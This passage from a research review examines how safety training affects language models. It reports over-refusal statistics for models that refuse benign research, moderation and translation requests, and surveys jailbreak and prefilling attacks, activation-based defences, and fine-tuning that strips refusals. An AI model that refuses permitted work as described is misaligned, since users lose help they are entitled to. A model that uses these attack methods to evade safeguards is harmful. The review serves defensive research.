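| Reason that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Leaving out the stock phrase nearly doubled the share of harmless questions that the model answered. To find out why, Kim and Kim chose five alarming keywords and trained one model for each. The training data for the "shoot" model, for instance, included the stock phrase only in answers to requests containing "shoot", about 51 of the 256. The other safe answers gave only a reason. Kim and Kim then asked each model 50 harmless questions for every keyword, such as where to shoot a good photo.

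| Keyword in the question | Answered, no stock phrases in training | Answered, stock phrase tied to this keyword | Answered, stock phrase tied to another keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For "drug", "steal" and "shoot", the models became more reluctant mainly when the stock phrase had accompanied that word. Compliance for "kill" dropped by only three questions out of 50. "Money" does not fit the pattern well. Compliance for that word fell from 60% to 42% even when the phrase had accompanied a different keyword, and by only three more questions when it had accompanied "money". Kim and Kim describe the results for the other keywords as comparable, which is true of four words but not of "money".

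Part of the problem comes from repeating the same phrase, even one unrelated to refusing. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the safe XSTest questions. Using 15 differently worded refusals raised the figure to 55%, still well below the 71% for reasons alone. A fixed opening probably gives the model a shortcut, because it can learn to produce the opening whenever it sees an alarming word and then continue with a warning, as it did in training.

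Kim and Kim also examined which words in a question most affected the start of the answer. For the model trained on reasons alone, these words carried the meaning of the request in 78 of 79 XSTest questions. For the model trained with stock phrases, they did so in 7, and in 48 they were isolated alarming words.

The proposed remedy is to train on reasons for refusing, without the stock refusal phrase, and preferably on reasons that name the requested act. "Counterfeiting money is illegal" works better than "this kind of behaviour is illegal". On four benchmarks that include jailbreaks, Llama gave harmful answers 20% of the time when trained on reasons alone and 21% when the stock phrase was included. The loss of safety was clearer on Mistral 7B, where compliance with MaliciousInstruct prompts rose from 0% to 8% when the reasons named the act.

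Researchers cannot apply this remedy to DeRTa as it stands, because RTO trains the model to produce the word "sorry". They would also have to change any test that identifies refusals by stock phrases, since it would count a refusal without one as compliance. A fixed refusal does not always cause over-refusal. Tian and colleagues used one in SafeHold without raising over-refusal, although the harmful answers in the same training data pushed the models towards complying.

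### Over-refusal after safety pretraining

SafeLM's training included safety material much earlier, during pretraining. Maini and colleagues tested the model on 300 requests from PHTest, a collection of harmless requests on sensitive or controversial subjects. Another model classified each answer as helpful, compliant but unhelpful, a partial refusal or a full refusal.

Maini and colleagues report "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in their introduction, but no apparent loss of helpfulness in their results section. They published the values only as a chart, so the safest reading is that any increase in over-refusal was small.

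The follow-up by Sam and colleagues, which used ordinary requests from Alpaca, suggests that the effect on helpfulness depends on how the model generates text. With normal sampling, models that received the safety material from the start of pretraining, or after 20% of it, complied slightly more often than the others. With SafeBeam, an earlier start led to slightly more refusals, although a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful. Alpaca is an easy test of over-refusal, since few of its requests look dangerous.

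SafeLM's rewritten pages may have helped, because they put many alarming words in harmless contexts, as Xue and colleagues' matched examples do. Nobody has tested the pages separately for this effect.

### Scores on general ability

Most of these methods change scores on tests of general ability by only a point or two. The table gives scores on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), first for a comparison model and then for a model trained with the method.

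| Method | Model | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeRTa | Llama 3 70B | 78.6 → 77.6 | 70.2 → 70.4 |
| DeRTa | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.6 → 89.0 | 78.4 → 77.6 |
| DeRTa | Mistral 8×7B | 55.0 → 55.8 | 63.0 → 63.6 |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.4 → 74.9 | 63.7 → 63.4 |
| Rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons | SafeLM, 1.7B | 7.0 → 4.7 | 27.4 → 28.8 |
| 20% toxic pretraining data | Olmo-1B | – | 31.2 → 32.8 |

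DeRTa reduced helpfulness most on the Instruct model, whose average over three tests fell from 89.3 to 87.0. On one of these tests, AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges general answers, the score fell from 97.8 to 94.3.

Harmful text may not have caused that loss. DeRTa's training data also included ordinary requests, and the comparison model was Meta's official release, which had no further training. The new examples may have been worse than Meta's own. The two models without earlier instruction tuning were compared with models trained on the same ordinary requests. The average fell by only 0.5 points for Llama, from 81.9 to 81.4, and rose slightly for Mistral.

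Differences of a few points are also hard to interpret. When Kim and Kim removed the stock phrases from their training data, Llama's MMLU score fell from 52.3 to 46.5, while Mistral's rose from 46.6 to 50.9. If the method itself helped or harmed performance, both scores should have moved in the same direction.

SafeLM's apparently substantial loss in mathematics is weak evidence about mathematical ability, because all the models in that comparison got over 90% of the questions wrong. Scores were also very low in Sam and colleagues' experiment, where the model trained with safety material from the start scored 7.4% on the same test and the model trained only on safe text scored 4.9%, so that result is weak evidence too.

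Some methods seriously damage a model's abilities. RepBend, for instance, lowered Llama's mathematics score by about a third. Methods that change activations or penalise harmful words therefore need a full set of ability tests. For refusal training, it is more urgent to measure over-refusal.

### Moderation, translation and history

Some people need a model to work with harmful text, such as moderators sorting abusive posts or historians translating accounts of war. Exposure to such text in training might make a model better at this work, or refusal training might make it decline more often. Several studies from 2026 measure refusals in legitimate work, but none of those described here compares models trained with and without harmful text. The closest evidence comes from pretraining. Longpre and colleagues found that models pretrained on less heavily filtered data were better at identifying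 toxic posts.

Refusals remain common in some fields. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on biology requests, and three refused more than half of the requests written to be legitimate research. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign requests but only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusals did not follow the level of risk.

In moderation, the rate of false refusals depends on the model and the posts. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) tested nine mostly small or older models by asking them to rewrite hateful posts in neutral language while keeping the meaning. The models refused between 3% and 32% of the time, counting as refusals any answers that did the task but added a moral lecture. Posts about nationality were 1.6 times as common among the refusals as in the data, and posts about religion 1.5 times. Swearwords mattered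 less. A moderation service built on such a model would therefore protect some groups less well than others.

Refusals also depended on the language of the post. When the researchers translated English posts into Chinese, had the model rewrite them, and translated the results back into English, refusals fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. The task and the meaning were the same, so the model must have been reacting partly to the English wording.

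Models refuse to classify hateful content less often than they refuse to rewrite it. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) found that most models rarely refused to classify posts combining text and images, but GPT-5 sometimes refused, including when a post used a hateful symbol to condemn it.

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when someone asks it to translate harmful text. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) count a model's refusal to translate a question about making a poisonous gas as an error. Chu and colleagues, who found that models often translated harmful material, treat compliance as the failure and cite prosecutions over translations of extremist texts. The same behaviour can therefore improve a model's score in one study and lower it in the other. Developers need to decide which requests are legitimate before they can use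 either score.

Maskey and colleagues also found that weakening refusal in general is a poor way to help these users. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmful requests shared a single direction in the activations, while mistaken refusals differed between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Removing the shared direction reduced correct refusals from 68% to 20% and mistaken refusals by less. Steering designed for each task eliminated the mistaken refusals in their tests and preserved more of the correct ones.

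A refusal may also come from a separate filter. *LLMs for Translation* (Tekgürler, 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate the memoirs of Osman Agha, an Ottoman soldier held as a prisoner of war in Austria for 11 years. After two attempts, 174 of 755 sentences (23%) remained untranslated. Google's safety ratings had marked these sentences as harassment, sexual content or another category of harm. The gaps are a problem for a historian, but they are not evidence about the effects of training on harmful text.

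For some historical research, the model has to imitate harmful text as well as understand it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained only on Polish texts from before 1918. When the researchers gave them a period phrase about "the Jewish question", the models continued with antisemitic newspaper prose. The researchers chose not to suppress such output, because it shows how people wrote at the time and suppressing it would make the models less useful to historians. The larger model also invented population figures that contradicted each other within three lines, so its output is not a reliable source of facts.

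## Resistance to jailbreaks and to later fine-tuning

A low attack success rate may mean that a defence is strong or that the attacks were weak. Researchers who propose a defence usually test it with published jailbreaks designed for models without that defence. A real attacker would look for weaknesses in the defence and keep trying.

### What makes a test strong

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences in this way, some against jailbreaks and others against malicious instructions hidden in documents that a model reads. For each defence, the team chose the type of attack most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The team also held a competition with over 500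 participants, who found successful attacks even where a fixed set of older attacks had always failed. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls attacks adapted to the defence a prerequisite for credible safety claims.

A good test also includes attacks unlike the training examples, because a model may learn to resist only the kinds it was trained on. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that researchers need both kinds of test to tell whether a model has improved generally or only learned to block particular attacks. For example, training with harmful prefixes alone worked against CompletingAttack but not against the less familiar CodeAttack.

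The definition of harm can change the result as much as the choice of attack. *Beyond Safe Data* scored answers in two ways, by searching for refusal phrases and by asking another model whether the answer tended to comply. Under the automated attack published with AdvBench, 89.9% of an ordinary safety-tuned model's answers to one set of requests contained no refusal, but only 21.2% tended to comply. Small models often write irrelevant or incoherent answers that neither refuse the request nor help an attacker. Even the second measure counted vague or partial help, and any sign of willingness, as compliance.

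Tests by another team matter because a defence's designers have little reason to keep looking for a successful attack once their own attempts fail. Even when testers choose attack settings honestly, their choice can determine which defence looks better. Simko and colleagues ran the same embedding attack with six settings. With one, it succeeded 20% of the time against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers. With another, it succeeded 2% of the time against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers.

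### DeRTa's own tests

DeRTa cut the average success rate of six attacks on Llama 3 70B to 8.8%, and *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports several further checks on this model.

Because RTO trains the model to write "sorry", an attacker might supply the apology and have the model continue from there. The DeRTa researchers tested this by starting each answer with a refusal, followed by an offer to give the harmful answer anyway. The model stayed safe on every request, which is encouraging because DeRTa's training never places harmful text after an apology. But the researchers used the same opening for every request and did not search for a more effective one. The passages that Lyu and colleagues inserted into refusals would be a harder test, because they contain harmful text. The DeRTa researchers acknowledge that their result does not rule out other adaptive attacks.

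They also tried 200 requests about crime in English, French, Spanish, German and Chinese. DeRTa's training data was entirely in English, but they report that the model stayed safe in all five languages. They give no results for a model with standard safety tuning, so it is unclear how much of this safety came from DeRTa. All five languages are also common in pretraining data, whereas some known jailbreaks use languages that are rare in it.

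In the main tests, the model always chose the most probable next token. Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so an attacker can repeat a request and hope for a different answer. Attack success rates against DeRTa stayed about the same under several ways of picking tokens. But a stable rate for single answers doesn't guarantee safety against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 attempts would be 64%.

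DeRTa does best on the definition of harm, since its low success rates also held under the stricter count of partly harmful answers.

The DeRTa paper acknowledges three limits: it tested only six attacks and five competing defences, DeRTa makes over-refusal worse without borderline examples, and all the data consisted of single exchanges. The paper says the method should extend to longer conversations, but DOOR's weak results against multi-turn attacks give some reason for doubt.

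### How the length of a harmful opening matters

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, tested prefilling attacks by starting the answers to 100 AdvBench requests with harmful text of different lengths. Attacks with longer openings succeeded more often.

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues found that starting a model's response with 25 harmful tokens cut the refusal rates of ordinary safety-tuned models on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%. The models included gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025.

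Success rates from different prefilling tests are therefore hard to compare. *Beyond Safe Data* used only the first 20 characters of each harmful answer, which for the message about the classmate's singing would be "People only clap bec". Zhang and colleagues used up to 2,500 tokens, so a defence that passes the first test may fail the second.

### DeepRefusal

Xie and colleagues' own defence, DeepRefusal, uses harmful prefixes and also interferes with the model's activations. It relies on the refusal direction, which they compute by subtracting the model's average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. Many jailbreaks work partly by weakening activations along this direction. DeepRefusal imitates this by removing the direction during training, so the model has to learn to refuse without it.

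If *h* is an activation and *r* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

$$h' = h-(r\cdot h)\,r$$

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The researchers randomly select each layer with a probability of 0.5, then each token within a selected layer with the same probability, so about a quarter of the activations lose the direction at any one time. Meanwhile, they train the model to refuse harmful requests, including some where the answer already begins with 20 to 25 harmful tokens. The data consists of 2,000 harmful, 4,000 ordinary and 500 borderline examples, and training takes about 45 minutes on a single GPU.

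The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on the same data with one or both parts of the method left out. Comparing these versions shows what the harmful prefixes contribute. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Training | Prefilling | Attack published with AdvBench | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 82.7 | 62.0 | 58.8 |
| With harmful prefixes | 3.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| With the refusal direction removed | 83.7 | 50.0 | 5.2 |
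| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Harmful prefixes provided almost all the protection against prefilling, and removing the refusal direction provided most of the protection against CodeAttack. Neither did much alone against the automated attack, but together they were very effective.

Further training on plain refusals alone made the Llama model more vulnerable to the automated attack, which had succeeded against the original model 24.0% of the time.

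DeepRefusal was less successful on Mistral 7B, where CodeAttack still succeeded 73.5% of the time. Harmful prefixes alone had not helped there either, as the attack succeeded 92.5% of the time, compared with 77.5% for plain refusals. This agrees with the DeRTa results and comes from a different team using different models.

The model also refuses some harmless requests, and how many depends on how often training removes the refusal direction. Llama refused 20.0% of a set of harmless but alarming requests after training with harmful prefixes alone, 28.5% with DeepRefusal and 49.5% when training removed the direction everywhere. It refused 39.5% after training on plain refusals, so in this experiment the harmful prefixes reduced over-refusal. The borderline examples were the same in each case.

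### Another test of harmful prefixes

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested DeepRefusal and the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues on five models. They used six jailbreaks, and for three of these they repeated the search for effective prompts on every defended model. This is a stronger test than reusing prompts that worked on the original model, although the search methods were not designed to defeat these defences.

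The table gives the results for recovery examples. Its last two columns show the percentage of 50 harmless XSTest questions that the models answered.

| Model | Average ASR before | Average ASR after | Harmless questions answered before | Harmless questions answered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2 | 2.2 | 72 | 30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9 | 2.2 | 98 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9 | 2.6 | 98 | 40 |
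| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5 | 39.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5 | 9.0 | 94 | 98 |

On the first three models, the attacks mostly failed, but the models also refused most of the harmless questions, so some of the apparent resistance may be a general tendency to refuse. On Gemma 2 9B, the training had little effect on either the attacks' success or the refusal of harmless questions. Only Qwen became considerably safer without refusing more harmless questions, and the automated attack published with AdvBench still succeeded against it 43% of the time.

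Over-refusal was probably worse here than in Xie and colleagues' experiment because Qi and colleagues used ordinary requests as harmless examples and included no borderline ones.

Zhang and colleagues also found that training on recovery examples did little to protect Gemma 2 9B. AutoDAN succeeded against the trained version 94% of the time, compared with 92% for the original. The two teams may have tested the same publicly released model, so their results may not be independent.

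DeepRefusal did better than recovery examples, with an average attack success rate of 3.3% across the five models, compared with 11.1%. It was still vulnerable to PAIR's reworded requests, which succeeded 26% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. The DeepRefusal models answered between 34% and 72% of the harmless questions.

Coalson and Hong were not neutral, because they were also proposing their own defence. Their method finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it and trains the model to refuse without it. It then repeats this ten times, each time also removing all the directions it found before. The resulting models had the lowest average ASR, 1.6%. For four of the five models tested, their version also answered more of the harmless questions than the DeepRefusal version did.

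The training data paired harmful requests with refusals and contained no harmful answers. A model can therefore learn to resist many jailbreaks without training on harmful answers like those DeRTa and DeepRefusal use as prefixes. However, none of the six attacks was a prefilling attack, the type against which harmful prefixes have helped most.

### Later tests of circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues reported that circuit breakers were highly reliable against unseen attacks, but other teams have since found large gaps in their protection. Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate with an attack that requires access to the model's parameters. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including circuit breakers, and concluded that none was robust. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, attacks adapted to the defence have also defeated other methods that work on a model's activations, including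 some that monitor thousands of dimensions at once.

A defence can be weak even against published attacks if they differ enough from its training data. Xie and colleagues found that, with circuit breakers, prefilling attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded only 0.6% of the time, but CodeAttack succeeded 45.7% of the time, about half its rate without a defence. On Llama 2 7B, circuit breakers lowered CodeAttack's success rate only from 49.0% to 42.1%.

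Circuit breakers may still make a successful attack less useful. Simko and colleagues note that most answers obtained by a strong automated attack were unusable. This would matter more to a developer who wants to stop a model from giving detailed instructions than to one who wants to stop it from writing any harmful sentence.

Xie and colleagues report from an independent test that circuit breakers cut Llama 3 8B's mathematics score from 75.4% to 42.8%, and they suggest that the method disrupts ordinary language. The lower score is probably a copying error. Their mathematics and general-knowledge scores for this model are identical, to two decimal places, to those they give for Mistral with circuit breakers, and Simko and colleagues measured 75.4% in mathematics for the same kind of Llama model.

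### Safety Reflection Pretraining compared with SafeLM

*Beyond Safe Data* compares Safety Reflection Pretraining, which adds a verdict after each segment of text, with SafeLM and an ordinary safety-tuned model. All three models have 1.7 billion parameters. The Safety Reflection model resisted prefilling and the automated attack better than the other two.

Most of that resistance came from fine-tuning on answers with verdicts, and pretraining on verdicts increased it further. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

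| Verdicts in | Prefilling | Automated attack, AdvBench requests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both stages | 7.5% | 1.6% |

All four models read the same web pages, so exposure to harmful text does not explain these differences.

The researchers then fine-tuned the finished models on harmful requests with harmful answers, as a malicious customer of an AI company might. Afterwards, the ASR was over 75% for both SafeLM and the ordinary model. With SafeBeam, which avoids continuations that are likely to lead to a warning tag, SafeLM's ASR was still over 60%. With Safety Reflection Pretraining, the ASR was 7%. Maini and colleagues had reported about 8% for SafeLM with SafeBeam, but that was after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics.

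SafeLM gave helpful answers to 88.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 96.0% for the model with verdicts, so greater helpfulness does not explain SafeLM's weaker results. The two models also differed in their pretraining text and fine-tuning data, and SafeLM had trained on about six times as many tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the verdicts.

The 7% also depends on two measures that only the company running the model can take. The company mixes about 30 examples from the original fine-tuning data into the customer's data, and it changes the chat template, the formatting that the software adds around each message. The new template ends with the token that opens a safety verdict, so the model has to begin its answer by judging the request. The researchers gave every model the extra examples, but only the model with verdicts could use the new template.

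They then removed both measures, as would happen if someone downloaded the model and fine-tuned it privately:

| Fine-tuning data | ASR with the company's measures | ASR without them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mathematics problems | 0% | 20.75% |
| Harmful answers | 7% | 79.5% |

Without the company's examples and template, the model was about as unsafe after harmful fine-tuning as SafeLM and the ordinary model had been. The researchers removed both together, so the result does not show which mattered more.

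Including verdicts in pretraining made some difference while the measures were in place. A model that had learned to give verdicts only during fine-tuning soon stopped giving them as harmful training continued, while the model trained on verdicts in both stages kept giving them for longer. Adding short explanations to the verdicts helped against prompt-based attacks but did not protect a model that users could fine-tune freely.

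### Other defences after fine-tuning

The effect of training with harmful prefixes also fades quickly under later fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the version of Gemma 2 9B trained on recovery examples on the ordinary requests in Alpaca. After 50 steps, its refusal rate after a 100-token harmful prefix had fallen from 90% to 10%.

Their own defence, which applies a probe to inserted formatting tokens, lasted much longer. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, it still stopped more than 99% of the harmful answers in the same test, and after fine-tuning on harmful answers, it stopped about 90%. Anyone running a downloaded copy can still switch the probe off.

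Xie and colleagues did not study fine-tuning attacks, so DeepRefusal's low attack success rates apply only while the model's parameters stay unchanged. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews defences for models that anyone can download and reports that fine-tuning is the dominant threat and that existing defences weaken as attackers vary their methods. It assumes that attackers will succeed in removing refusals, and proposes training the model to give them false information when they do.
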